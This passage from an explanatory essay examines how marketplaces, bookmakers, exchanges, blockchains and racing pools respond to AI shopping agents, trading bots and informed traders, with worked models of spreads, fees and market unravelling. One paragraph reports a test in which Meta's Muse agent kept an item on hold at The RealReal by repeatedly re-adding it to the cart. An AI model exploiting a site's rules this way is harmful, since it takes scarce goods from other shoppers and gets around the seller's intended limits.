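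Advertising may explain some of Amazon's objection. Amazon told the court that traffic from AI agents forces it to filter out false advertising views before it bills advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's blunter explanation, that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site. If so, an agent costs Amazon money even when it pays full price.

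In March 2026, a federal judge barred Perplexity's AI assistant from Amazon while the case continued. The judge found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorization. An appeals court lifted the ban on August 4, concluding that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and Perplexity was not. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, and the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

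The ruling concerned only a temporary ban and two anti-hacking laws, one federal and one Californian. The judges left open claims based on contract, negligence and other wrongs, and an AI company whose own servers contacted Amazon directly might still lose. The decision does not require Amazon to let agents in, and the judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon might now bring claims against users. A user who sends an agent to a site that forbids it could face a penalty even if the agent's developer does not.

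eBay has relied on its terms. Its user agreement already prohibited access by any automated means without permission. A version in force since February 20, 2026 adds "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models and any process that tries to place orders without human review, as Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*, shows by comparing the two texts. The ban is therefore older than shopping agents, and the new wording mostly removes doubt about whether it covers them. It also leaves room for exceptions. eBay's instructions for automated visitors block agents from its shopping cart but exempt Google's shopping bot, according to CX Network.

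An agent's access to a site can depend on more than the written terms. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*, describes a user whose agent, Meta's Muse, compiled a daily list of watches for sale on eBay for several weeks until eBay blocked it. The agent searched the listings but left the purchases to its user. An eBay spokesperson said that the company has no blanket ban and permits some navigation by agents, but did not explain why Muse had lost access. By November 12, Muse could reach the site only some of the time, and it sometimes sent users to other sites that copied eBay's listings.

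Apetrei reports that Amazon blocks outside agents entirely, Target admits them in some cases, and Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. Morton (2026) reports in *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* that Depop, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, will restrict AI agents in its American terms starting January 1, 2027.

An agent can also exploit a rule that works well enough when only people use it. The RealReal, a site for second-hand designer goods, holds an item for a shopper who puts it in a cart. Apetrei describes a test in October 2026 in which Muse kept an item on hold by repeatedly adding it to the cart. Few people would have the patience to do this. The RealReal updated its defences against bots after the report.

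### The law against ticket bots

In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 outlaws one kind of automated buying. It prohibits getting around a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or the order of its queue. It also prohibits reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the scheme, or knew or should have known about it. The act covers tickets to concerts, sports and similar public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

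The act protects the way the seller has chosen to share out scarce tickets. Despite its name, it does not prohibit bots as such. A program that waits its turn and buys the permitted number of tickets does not break the act merely by being a program, but a person who gets past the seller's controls by hand could. Liability does not depend on how much the buyer earns, and the act does not restrict ordinary resale at a profit.

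In its first cases, in 2021, the Federal Trade Commission accused three New York ticket brokers of using software, false names and hundreds of credit cards to buy more tickets than the limits allowed. The brokers settled for civil penalties of about $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

The BOTS Act avoids a problem Amazon faced in its case against Perplexity. Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers, whereas liability under the ticket law depends on who got around a control. Before Congress passed the act, ticket sellers had to use more general laws. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, whose software helped brokers grab scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, and RMG helped by routing their requests through many internet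 addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman suggests that the two cases may be compatible if a software company becomes responsible once it helps its users enough, although nobody yet knows how much help that requires.

### Barring winners and barring programs

To tell whether a business objects to winning or to automation, it helps to ask how it would treat a person who wins and a program that loses:

| Restriction | A person who wins | A program that loses |
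|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker's limit on skilled bettors | Restricted | Left alone |
| eBay's ban on automated buying | Left alone | Barred |
| BOTS Act | Barred only from getting around controls | Barred only from getting around controls |
| Nevada's ban on card-counting devices | Left alone | Barred |

The last row refers to a 1985 law that made it a crime to use a device to keep track of cards in a Nevada casino. Counting cards in one's head remains legal, although the casino can still ask the counter to leave.

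Businesses often mix objections to automation with objections to winning. A bookmaker may treat rapid, regular betting as a sign of skill and restrict a program before knowing whether it wins. Its terms may also forbid automated betting, which gives it a simpler reason to close a winning program's account. The Hong Kong Jockey Club, by contrast, welcomed Benter's computerised betting until his team's winnings grew too large.

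If a site objects to automation, an agent's owner can ask for permission, use an approved connection or have a person confirm each order. None of these helps with a bookmaker that objects to losing money, because a skilled bettor who placed the same bets by hand would get the same limit. Having the agent stop winning would defeat the purpose of using it.

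## Wider spreads, higher fees and other price responses

A dealer or exchange can respond to winners by charging more for trading instead of turning them away. This works even when the dealer or exchange cannot tell who has an edge, but then customers without one usually pay more too.

### A spread that covers the losses

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed how a dealer can break even without recognising which traders are informed. In the simplest version of the model, an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $1. A share *m* of traders know the value, and they buy if it is $1 and sell if it is $0. The others don't know it and are equally likely to buy or sell. Everyone trades one unit, and competition forces the dealer to set prices at which it just breaks even.

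If the asset is worth $1, the next trader is a buyer with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, which equals (1 + *m*)/2. If it is worth $0, only uninformed traders buy, and the probability is (1 − *m*)/2. These two probabilities add up to 1 and both values were equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the asset is worth $1, given that someone wants to buy it, is (1 + *m*)/2. That is also its average value when someone buys, and therefore the dealer's break-even selling price. The same reasoning gives the price at which the dealer buys:

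ask = (1 + *m*)/2

bid = (1 − *m*)/2

spread = ask − bid = *m*

| Informed share | Bid | Ask | Uninformed trader's average loss | Informed trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 5 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 35 cents | 65 cents | 15 cents | 35 cents |

Out of 100 traders at *m* = 0.1, the ten informed traders make a total of $4.50 and the 90 uninformed traders lose the same amount. At *m* = 0.3, 30 informed traders make $10.50 and 70 uninformed traders lose it. The dealer breaks even in both cases. Uninformed traders pay three times as much per trade at *m* = 0.3, although they behave no differently.

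When the spread triples, the best-informed traders lose less than a quarter of their profit, but an agent with weaker information can lose its whole edge. If its research indicates a 60% chance that the asset will be worth $1 and a 40% chance that it will be worth nothing, the agent makes five cents on average by buying at 55 cents but would lose five by buying at 65.

The dealer also learns from each trade. At *m* = 0.1, a purchase raises its estimate of the asset's value from 50 to 55 cents, so it asks the next buyer for 60 cents and, if that one buys too, asks the one after for 65. An informed trader who splits a large order into small ones therefore pays a higher price for each successive piece. These price changes gradually correct a wrong price, whereas the spread only makes trading on it less profitable. All this assumes that uninformed traders accept the wider spread, and many may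 prefer to stop trading.

### Different prices for different customers

A dealer that can tell its customers apart may raise its charge only for those whose trades lose it money. Currency dealers often quote different prices to different customers, and past markouts are one basis for doing so. The customer in the earlier markout example gained $40 per million euros after paying the dealer's $20 charge, so the dealer would have to charge that customer $60 to break even, but could keep charging everyone else $20. The customer would then trade only when it expected the price to move by more than $60. The remaining trades would cost the dealer more on average than the past trades did, so it might have to raise the charge again.

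Some currency dealers instead reserve the right to refuse a trade at the price they quoted, a practice called last look. The dealer holds the request for some milliseconds, checks the customer's credit and the latest market price, and then accepts or rejects it. This defends directly against latency arbitrage, because the dealer will often refuse a trade at a stale price once its data catch up.

Last look can also cost customers who have no information about where the price is heading. Suppose that while the dealer waits, the price rises by $70 per million euros in 10% of requests to buy and falls by $70 in another 10%. If the dealer refuses only after a rise, the customer has to pay $70 more in those cases but still pays the original price after a fall. That costs the customer $7 per million euros on average. A dealer that also refused after falls would remove this bias, because the customer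 could then buy at the lower price.

In 2015, New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million over its use of last look. The bank rejected trades it expected to lose money on, whether or not the customer was a latency trader, and gave vague answers to customers who asked why. Under the FX Global Code, a voluntary set of standards for currency trading, dealers should now disclose how they use last look.

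### Betfair's charge on consistent winners

Betfair runs an exchange where users bet against one another, and it had long advertised that it welcomed winners. In September 2008 it introduced a Premium Charge that raised charges for its most successful customers from around 5% to 20%, as Cobb reported in *Betfair faces criticism for massive rise in charges* (2008). Betfair said the Premium Charge would affect fewer than 0.5% of its customers.

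The charge fell on customers who rarely lost. Betfair's normal commission was a percentage of a customer's net winnings in each market, with no refund for losing markets. If the commission is 5% and two customers each bet in 100 markets, winning or losing £100 in each, the one who wins in 95 makes £9,000 and pays £475, about 5% of the profit. The one who wins in 55 makes £1,000 and pays £275, or 27.5%. Only the first would owe the extra charge, because their commission came to less than 20% of their profit.

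Betfair compared each customer's charges with their profits over 60 weeks. If the charges came to less than 20% of the profits, it collected either that week's shortfall or the shortfall for the whole 60 weeks, whichever was smaller, according to a copy of the rule posted by wit, a member of a horse racing forum. Suppose a customer made £60,000 over the 60 weeks and paid £6,000 in charges, including £150 on the £2,000 they made in the latest week. Their shortfall was £250 for the week and £6,000 for the 60 weeks, so they owed another £250.

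Betfair's co-founder Andrew Black defended the charge in a blog post that was later deleted but is preserved in a forum thread started by Seagull, *Andrew Blacks words regarding the new charges*. Black wrote that many of the affected customers ran aggressive bots that together cost Betfair millions a year, and that its executives thought they had been undercharging. The second reason fits the rule better. The owner of a losing bot owed nothing extra, even though the bot put the same load on Betfair's computers as a winning one, and winning customers who used no bots could owe a lot. Seagull gives the example of a Racing Post journalist who used no bots and whose charges over 60 weeks would have risen from £13,779 to £36,834.

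In July 2011, Betfair raised the top rate to 60%. Horse Racing Nation's *Betfair to charge big bettors more* reports that the new rate applied to customers who had made more than £250,000 in total, bet in over 1,000 markets and generated commission of less than 40% of their profits. Betfair said the increase would protect smaller players.

Betfair replaced its Premium Charge with an "Expert Fee" on January 6, 2025. The fee depends on a customer's profit over the past 52 weeks, with no extra charge below £25,000, 20% up to £100,000 and 40% above that, according to Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025*. Betfair expected half of the customers who had paid the old charge to pay nothing extra. The change came after years of falling betting volume on the exchange, and its managing director spoke of building liquidity, so Betfair may have wanted to bring back some winning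 customers.

Because the charge is a share of profit, it shrinks an edge without eliminating it. A 5% edge becomes roughly 4% after a 20% charge, and any bet that was worth making before is still worth making. But the charge can make the research behind the bets unprofitable. A trader who makes £300,000 a year and spends £150,000 on data and software keeps £90,000 after a 20% charge, but loses £30,000 after a 60% charge.

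Betfair also avoids much of the bookmaker's problem of telling skill from luck. A lucky customer may have to pay the fee, but only out of money they have won, which is a milder mistake than cutting an ordinary bettor's stakes to a few dollars. But the fee depends on each person having only one account. Someone who made £90,000 through four accounts, with £22,500 in each, would stay below the threshold unless Betfair linked the accounts.

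### Polymarket's fees on short-term crypto bets

Polymarket offers contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency will rise or fall over the next few minutes. Trading these contracts was free until January 2026. Bots watched prices on the large crypto exchanges, bought on Polymarket before its odds caught up, and sold moments later, according to *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026). The bots bought mostly when the odds were near 50/50.

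Polymarket (2026) dates the first fees, on 15-minute contracts, to January 5. Only takers pay, meaning traders who accept a price that someone else has posted. The fee is highest for contracts near 50 cents, and Polymarket has changed it twice since for 15-minute Bitcoin contracts:

| Period | Fee on a 50-cent contract | Share of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.78 cents | 1.56% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.75 cents | 3.5% |
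| From November 20, 2026 | 1.25 cents | 2.5% |

Suppose a bot buys a contract for 50 cents when it is worth 51.5. Without fees, its edge is 3%. If it holds the contract until the result, its edge is 1.4% with the January fee and 0.5% with the November fee, and it loses money with the spring fee. If it sells quickly by accepting someone's offer, it pays the fee twice, and even at the January rate the two fees exceed the gain. Chepkova wrote that the fee exceeded the typical arbitrage margin, but gave its peak as about 3.15%, twice the rate Polymarket published.

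Polymarket explained the fee in its *Maker Rebates Program* as a way to deepen markets and tighten spreads, and did not mention latency arbitrage. The fees would fund payments to makers, who post prices for others to accept. Makers were to receive all of the fees from January 9 to 11 and 20% the following week. Armani (2026), in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, counted $23.7 million in fees by March 30, of which makers received about 20–25%. By then Polymarket was charging fees in most categories, including politics and weather, where bots cannot simply copy a price from a crypto exchange. The Defiant's *Polymarket Bets on Degens* (2026) had already questioned whether the January fee was aimed at bots. The pursuit of revenue explains the expansion of fees at least as well as an effort to stop latency arbitrage does.

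Bots kept trading after the fee was introduced. Armani found that automated accounts made up 62% of the volume in 15-minute markets and 55% in the newer 5-minute ones between mid-February and mid-March. There is no comparable figure from before the fee, so the fee may still have driven some bots out.

A fee on takers also misses winners who act as makers. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined 738,393 trades in 5-minute Bitcoin markets over about a day. Makers profited, mainly because the positions they held at the end won, not from earning the spread. Akey and colleagues found that losers across Polymarket tended to accept posted prices, so the fee falls mostly on traders who were already losing.

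Fees may even have widened spreads. They began in different months for different market categories, and *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) used this to compare markets with and without them. In its main sample, which excludes short-term crypto contracts, spreads widened by an estimated 0.8 cents after fees began, and a measure of informed trading rose. Its proposed explanation follows Glosten and Milgrom's logic. When trading costs more, ordinary traders cut back more than informed ones, so market makers face a larger share of informed traders and widen the spread to protect themselves.

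The size of this effect is doubtful. The paper warns that its standard errors are probably too small and that informed trading was already changing before the fees. Its yearly figures show a median spread only 0.1 cents wider in 2026 than in 2025. Still, the estimated effect is the opposite of Polymarket's stated aim.

Like other trading costs, fees can leave a wrong price uncorrected. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of prediction-market strategies, applied progressively higher fees to a fixed set of trades. With a 1% fee, one version of a strategy had a negative median return, though its average return was still positive. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises the possibility that contracts on unlikely outcomes stay overpriced because fees deter people from selling them.

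Polymarket says it has also returned up to 60% of fees to takers in the top tier of its rebate scheme since November 20. Tiers depend on trading volume, so a very active bot could pay as little as half a cent on a 50-cent Bitcoin contract, while an occasional bettor pays 1.25 cents.

### Bots that probe the Base blockchain

On a blockchain, an agent can impose costs on others even when its trades fail. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) studies arbitrage on Base, a fast blockchain with low fees, from June 2025 to February 2026. In these trades, a bot swaps one token for others through several exchanges and ends with more of the original token than it started with.

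A targeted bot finds a profitable route on its own computers, then submits a transaction for that route only. A probing bot repeatedly submits transactions that check prices at many exchanges as they run and trade only if they find a profit. Route-checking bots fall between the two, choosing a route in advance but checking its prices before trading. Each attempt uses gas, the unit in which blockchains measure and charge for computing work.

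Wu and Öz found 21.4 million successful arbitrages and 986 million failed attempts, which they call spam. Each week, they sampled each bot's successful trades and classified the bot as probing if it had looked up prices at exchanges it did not then use.

| Kind of bot | Successes | Failed attempts | Failures per success | Share of all gas on Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 7.67 million | 23.6 million | 3 | 1.45% |
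| Route-checking | 8.83 million | 27.6 million | 3 | 0.75% |
| Probing | 4.87 million | 934.3 million | 192 | 20.04% |

Probing bots made 23% of the arbitrages but 95% of the spam. They paid the most per success, 0.000253 ether compared with 0.000095 for targeted bots. Probing can still be profitable because it may find a route that nobody programmed in advance.

Wu and Öz built a model to predict how rule changes would affect each kind. In the model, new bots keep entering until the expected profit is zero, as in the earlier share example with research costs. All the bots that can reach an opportunity in time are equally likely to win it. Probing transactions look up so many prices that they may not fit into the earliest available space in a block, in which case only targeted bots compete.

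Suppose the opportunities could support 20 targeted bots alone, or 60 probing bots alone if every probe fitted into the earliest space. If each probe has an 80% chance of fitting, the model settles at 6 targeted bots and 42 probing bots. If the chance is 40%, it settles at 18 targeted bots and 6 probing bots. If the chance is below one in three, no probing bot can break even.

Base made such a change on July 7, 2025, with a system called Flashblocks. It went from ordering transactions in two-second blocks to ordering them in 200-millisecond slices, the first of which had little room for heavy transactions. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with four weeks after and found that active probing bots fell from 782 to 157, while targeted bots rose from 134 to 207. The probing bots that disappeared had typically looked up prices 57 times before a trade, while the few that survived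 cut their lookups from 39 to 12.

Some of the probing bots would probably have left anyway. Their weekly number had been falling since mid-June as a boom in AI-themed tokens faded. But their share of trading volume had held steady until Flashblocks, and they kept leaving afterwards while overall arbitrage recovered. The new ordering therefore probably caused much of the decline.

The amount of spam barely changed, with failed attempts by probing bots rising from 68.4 million to 70.5 million. The average probing bot now made more than four times as many attempts a week. Flashblocks had made heavy probes less competitive without making frequent ones more expensive. The average success rate of targeted bots rose from 36% to 44%, probably because less time passed between spotting an opportunity and trading on it.

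Probing also returned when two tokens launched in early September, which gave bots something new to find. The number of active probing bots jumped to 220 in one week, and 464 of the 504 probing bots active that month appeared only during the surge. Once the routes became familiar, targeted bots took the largest share of trading in both tokens.

Base then made each attempt more expensive by introducing a minimum fee on December 4 of 200,000 wei per unit of gas (a wei is a billionth of a billionth of an ether). By February 19 it had raised the minimum in steps to 5 million wei. At typical gas use, the 192 failures per successful probe cost at least 0.00001 ether at the first minimum and 0.00027 ether at the last. A targeted bot's three failures cost about 0.000005 ether even at the 5 million wei minimum.

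Probing bots fell from 22.0% to 8.4% of active bots over this period, and targeted bots reached 71.1%. Unlike Flashblocks, the fee did not favour lighter probes. The remaining bots looked up prices slightly more often than before, but their successful attempts earned enough to cover the failed ones. The evidence is weaker here because the fee increases came close together, the market slowed in December and only one week of data follows the last increase.

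Before Flashblocks, failed probes used between a third and almost half of Base's gas each week. Their share later fell to about 15% and declined further as the minimum fee rose, apart from temporary surges. Everyone on Base pays the minimum fee, but it comes to only a millionth of an ether for a single transaction of 200,000 gas.

### Who pays, and whether the flaw remains

| Response | Does it need to identify the winner? | Who else pays? | What happens to the flaw? |
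|---|---|---|---|
| Wider spread | No | All uninformed traders | Taxed, though quotes also move towards the true value |
| Customer-specific prices | Yes | Customers the dealer misjudges | Taxed |
| Last look | No | Customers whose price moves by chance | Blocked, but quotes still go stale |
| Betfair's charge | Yes, by past profit | Lucky winners | Taxed |
| Polymarket's taker fee | No | Everyone who accepts a posted price | Taxed |
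| Finer ordering on Base | No | Anyone sending heavy transactions | Heavy probes lose out, but price gaps remain |
| Minimum fee on Base | No | Every user, in proportion to gas | Taxed on every attempt |

A response that does not identify who is profiting from an edge usually makes bystanders pay, but the minimum fee on Base cost ordinary users very little. Probing bots needed hundreds of attempts for each success, so a fee on every attempt cost them far more than it cost anyone else. Polymarket's fee cannot separate bots from ordinary users in this way, because a latency bot and an ordinary bettor pay the same fee when each buys one contract.

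None of these charges fixes the cause of the mispricing. A dealer with a faster data feed would have fewer stale quotes and could then charge everyone less. In August 2026, Polymarket fixed a different flaw in its short-term crypto markets by starting to settle them on an average price instead of a single reading.

Charges also affect which agents are worth running. A fee per attempt favours agents that can test ideas privately and act only on the best ones, as targeted bots do on Base. They lose that advantage when the charge is on profit, because failed attempts then incur no charge.

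## When ordinary participants and liquidity providers leave

Ordinary traders can stop trading when the spread widens. Each one who leaves slightly raises the share of informed traders in the market, so the dealer has to widen the spread again for those who remain.

### How a market unravels

George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe this process in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $1,000, owners of the better half keep their cars. The cars on sale are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. At $750, more owners withdraw, and the average value to buyers falls to about $560. At any price, the cars on sale are worth less to buyers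 on average than the price, so nobody trades.

Economists call this unravelling. In a market with informed traders, the uninformed ones withdraw. In Glosten and Milgrom's simplest model, where an asset turns out to be worth $0 or $1, the dealer's break-even spread equals the informed share of traders. Suppose there are 90 uninformed traders, and each stays only while the spread is below a personal limit. The limits run evenly from 0 to 40 cents. At a spread of *s* dollars, 90 × (1 − *s*/0.4) of them stay, which is 90 − 225*s*. If *I* informed traders always stay, the market settles where

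*s* = *I* / (*I* + 90 − 225*s*)

With ten informed traders and everyone present, the spread starts at 10 cents. A quarter of the uninformed have limits below that and leave, which raises the spread to 12.9 cents and drives out a few more. The table follows this process with ten informed traders and with twelve:

| Round | Spread, 10 informed | Uninformed left | Spread, 12 informed | Uninformed left |
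|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 cents | 68 | 11.8 cents | 64 |
| 2 | 12.9 cents | 61 | 15.9 cents | 54 |
| 3 | 14.1 cents | 58 | 18.1 cents | 49 |
| 5 | 14.9 cents | 56 | 20.7 cents | 43 |
| 10 | 15.2 cents | 56 | 25.4 cents | 33 |
| 12 | 15.2 cents | 56 | 28.6 cents | 26 |
| 13 | 15.2 cents | 56 | 32.0 cents | 18 |
| 14 | 15.2 cents | 56 | 39.9 cents | 0 |

With ten informed traders, the departures eventually stop and 56 uninformed traders remain. With twelve, the departures slow for a while, then speed up until nobody is left. An observer might think this market was settling between rounds 5 and 10, when only about two people leave per round.

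Multiplying out the equation gives 225*s*² − (90 + *I*)*s* + *I* = 0, which has a solution only if (90 + *I*)² is at least 900*I*. That condition fails once *I* passes about 11.4. An eleventh informed trader raises the final spread from 15 to 19 cents and drives out eight uninformed traders, and a twelfth drives out the remaining 48. If everyone trades once, eleven informed traders make $4.48 in total, but twelve eventually make nothing because there are no uninformed traders left to trade with.

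Removing the two extra informed traders afterwards would not restore the market. With only ten informed traders left, the spread is $1, so no uninformed trader would return alone, and about 25 would have to return together.

The sharp threshold depends on the assumptions. Real people's limits won't be so evenly spaced, and some informed traders would leave as their profits fell. An observer therefore can't tell from a slow decline alone whether a market is about to settle or empty.

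### Computer teams in racing pools

In a racing pool, which has no spread, ordinary bettors pay the track's cut plus whatever the computer teams win from them. Thoroughbred Daily News' *State of the Industry* estimates that the teams placed 20 to 30% of the $11.8 billion bet on American racing in 2025. Daily Racing Form's estimate of their share is a little higher.

The published figures show how much the teams stake but not what each group gets back, so the cost to ordinary bettors has to be estimated. Suppose the track keeps 20% and the teams lose 5% of what they stake. They can still profit, because tracks pay rebates to very large bettors. If the teams supply a share *c* of the pool, everyone else gets back

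(0.80 − 0.95*c*) / (1 − *c*)

per dollar staked. Without the teams, they would lose 20 cents per dollar. They lose 23.8 cents if the teams supply a fifth of the pool and 26.4 cents if they supply 30%. As in the spread example, the loss grows as ordinary bettors leave, because the teams' share rises. But a smaller pool also has less capacity, so the teams would probably bet less, which slows the process.

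On February 5, 2026, the New York Racing Association extended its limits on computer betting teams, requiring them to stop betting one minute before the start in all the pools it had not already restricted. It suspended the rule a day later while technicians upgraded the betting system, and it expected the work to be finished by February 11, according to Daily Racing Form. The association's chief executive, David O'Rourke, called this kind of betting "destructive of the customer experience", Horse Racing Nation reported.

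The best evidence that ordinary bettors respond comes from the five-day Belmont Stakes festival. Thoroughbred Daily News' *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* reports that the teams bet $22.1 million in 2026, down from $40.0 million in 2025, and that their share of all money bet fell from 20.2% to 11%. These figures imply that everyone else bet about $179 million, up from $158 million. By the formula above, ordinary bettors' average loss would have fallen by about two cents per dollar bet.

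But a festival of famous races draws people for many reasons, and the results were different at a winter meeting at Aqueduct, another New York track. AlienWP's *Horse Racing Is Losing Casual Bettors*, a weaker source, reports that the teams' share of betting there fell from about 22% to 13% while total betting fell by 24%, partly because of bad weather and fewer races. If those figures cover the same two meetings, ordinary bettors also bet about 15% less.

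Other tracks have reason to welcome the teams. Sam Houston, in Texas, began taking bets from a group called Elite Turf Club in 2025. Horse Racing Nation's *Sam Houston* reports that average betting was 14.5% below the previous year's level in the first three weeks of the year and 34.2% above it in the last six. Much of that increase was presumably the teams' own money, so it is weak evidence about whether local bettors stayed. Saratoga Living's *What Computer-Assisted Wagering Means for the Future of New York Horse Betting* reports that some track operators also own such groups. A bill introduced in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) would go further than New York's limits by forbidding special rebates, access or speed for any class of bettor in the pools.

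Thoroughbred Daily News writes that the human bettor "has largely left the building". By its figures, people without computer teams still bet about $8 billion a year, but after inflation that is less than a third of the total at the 2003 peak. The teams are only one possible cause, because casinos and legal sports betting have given gamblers alternatives. The decline continued in the first half of 2026, when average betting per race day fell 2.4%, according to TrueNicks' *Dollars and Sense*. TrueNicks' *NTRA Calls for Restoring Full Deduction on Winnings* reports that the industry's trade body blames the 2026 decline on a new tax rule. Gamblers can no longer deduct all their losses from their winnings, so someone who breaks even can owe tax.

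### Poker bots

An online poker room takes a small cut of each pot, called the rake, and has no stake in who wins, but it needs losing players who keep depositing money. How Gambling Works' *Kalshi's Favorite Lie* makes the same point about prediction markets, and argues that professionals keep the tables busy only because they can win money there.

Poker programs have been able to beat good players for years. In 2019, the program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. That spring, the site partypoker announced that it had closed 277 bot accounts in about four months and seized roughly $735,000 to return to the players the bots had beaten. It later stopped customers from downloading records of their hands and made everyone choose a new screen name. Both changes made it harder for a bot, or a human professional, to build a file on weak opponents.

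The site could count only the bots it caught, and closures do not show how many people quit because of bots. Poker rooms have also lost players for unrelated reasons, such as when American prosecutors forced the largest sites out of the United States in 2011.

### Pools that cannot reprice

An automated market maker is a smart contract that holds two tokens and exchanges one for the other at a price set by a fixed formula. Unlike a dealer, it cannot raise its charges or turn a customer away. Liquidity providers deposit the tokens and share the trading fees. Their main defence against traders who profit at the pool's expense is to withdraw their tokens.

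In the most common design, the product of the two token amounts stays constant apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and $200,000, so its price is $2,000 per ether. The price on a large exchange then rises 5%, to $2,100. An arbitrageur buys 2.41 ether from the pool for $4,939, which raises the pool's price to $2,100, and sells it on the exchange for $5,061. Ignoring fees, the arbitrageur makes $122, and the providers have $122 less than if they had sold the same ether at the exchange's price.

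Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, gave this shortfall its name. Rebalancing here means making the same trades as the pool, but at the outside market price. For a pool of this design, they proved that

daily loss to arbitrageurs / value of the pool = σ² / 8

where σ is the daily volatility of the price. At a volatility of 5%, the loss is 0.03125% a day, which is $125 for the $400,000 pool and would add up to about 11% in a year. With a 0.3% fee, the pool needs about $42,000 of trading a day to cover it.

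Whether the fees cover the loss depends on the pool. Milionis and colleagues studied a pool of ether and dollar-backed tokens from August 2021 to July 2022. The pool was on Uniswap v2, an older version of the largest such exchange. Fees exceeded losses to arbitrageurs by about 8% of the pool's value a year, but providers still lost 6% overall because the price of ether fell.

Fritsch and Canidio (2024), in *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity*, compared liquidity providers' fees with their simulated arbitrage losses in 2022 and 2023. Fees did not cover losses in most of the largest Uniswap v3 pools, and in one of the busiest they covered only about 80%. Pools for less popular tokens often did better, and in 2023 fees in the older v2 pools were around three times the losses. The v3 pools may have done worse because v3 lets providers concentrate their money near the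 current price and move it as the price changes. Active providers may then take fees from passive ones, and the study measured only passive deposits.

Hundreds of millions of dollars nevertheless stayed in the losing pools. One explanation is that providers who watched only their balances could not see what they were losing to arbitrageurs. In the v2 pool, annual returns had a standard deviation of 42%, almost all of it from changes in the price of ether. By the formula used earlier for bettors, a shortfall of 5% a year would take about 280 years to show up. When Milionis and colleagues subtracted the effect of ether's price, the standard deviation fell to about half a percent, and the same shortfall would show up in about two weeks.

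Withdrawals from such a pool can also stop on their own, unlike departures in the spread example, because they can raise returns for the providers who stay. The loss to arbitrageurs per dollar deposited depends only on volatility, so it stays the same when a provider leaves. If ordinary traders pay as much in fees as before, each remaining dollar earns more. A pool where fees cover 80% of losses would break even once providers had withdrawn a fifth of the money. The effect is weaker if traders move to bigger pools, where a large order shifts the price less.

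### Losing users on prediction markets

Prediction markets can grow rapidly even as their users take large losses. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* (2026) reports that more than half of the accounts that bet on the November elections lost money. The top 1% took 91% of the profits, about $23 million.

That concentration partly reflects who staked the most. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the trading in congressional markets. Accounts that stake most of the money will collect most of the profits even if they bet no better than anyone else. Picking out the most profitable accounts after the results are known also makes luck look like skill. The figures are stronger evidence that most users lose than that the top 1% have an edge.

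Takers on Kalshi lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, about 1.8% of the $32 billion traded, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). The institute counts every taker as an ordinary user, but some are professionals. If those professionals made money overall, ordinary takers lost more than $583.5 million.

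Davis-Diver, writing in The American Prospect, cites a study in which Kalshi's takers lost 1.12% per trade on average. Takers had made money on average before professional trading firms began posting prices there. Susquehanna, the first of these firms, arrived in April 2024. Its arrival may explain the change, but so may the many new users who joined for that year's election. Davis-Diver also cites an analysis of users' first three months, in which the worst-performing 25% of users lost 28 cents per dollar on Kalshi, compared with 11 cents on other gambling sites.

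Many losing users seem to know that they are losing. Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reports on a September survey. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket combined still rose from $1.8 billion to $24.2 billion in the year to April 2026, according to the Roosevelt Institute. Some of that growth could come from professionals trading with one another, and trading totals do not measure how many people took part.

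Still, growth on that scale gives no sign of a net exit by the spring of 2026. Losing users may have been quitting quickly while advertising and elections brought in replacements. In that case, the markets would start to shrink when they ran out of newcomers, with little sign of it beforehand in the totals. A better test would compare how often accounts stop trading after a loss with how often they stop after a win. This could be studied on Polymarket, where trading records are public. Kalshi is harder to study because its data partner ended free access to detailed results in May and now charges $40,000.

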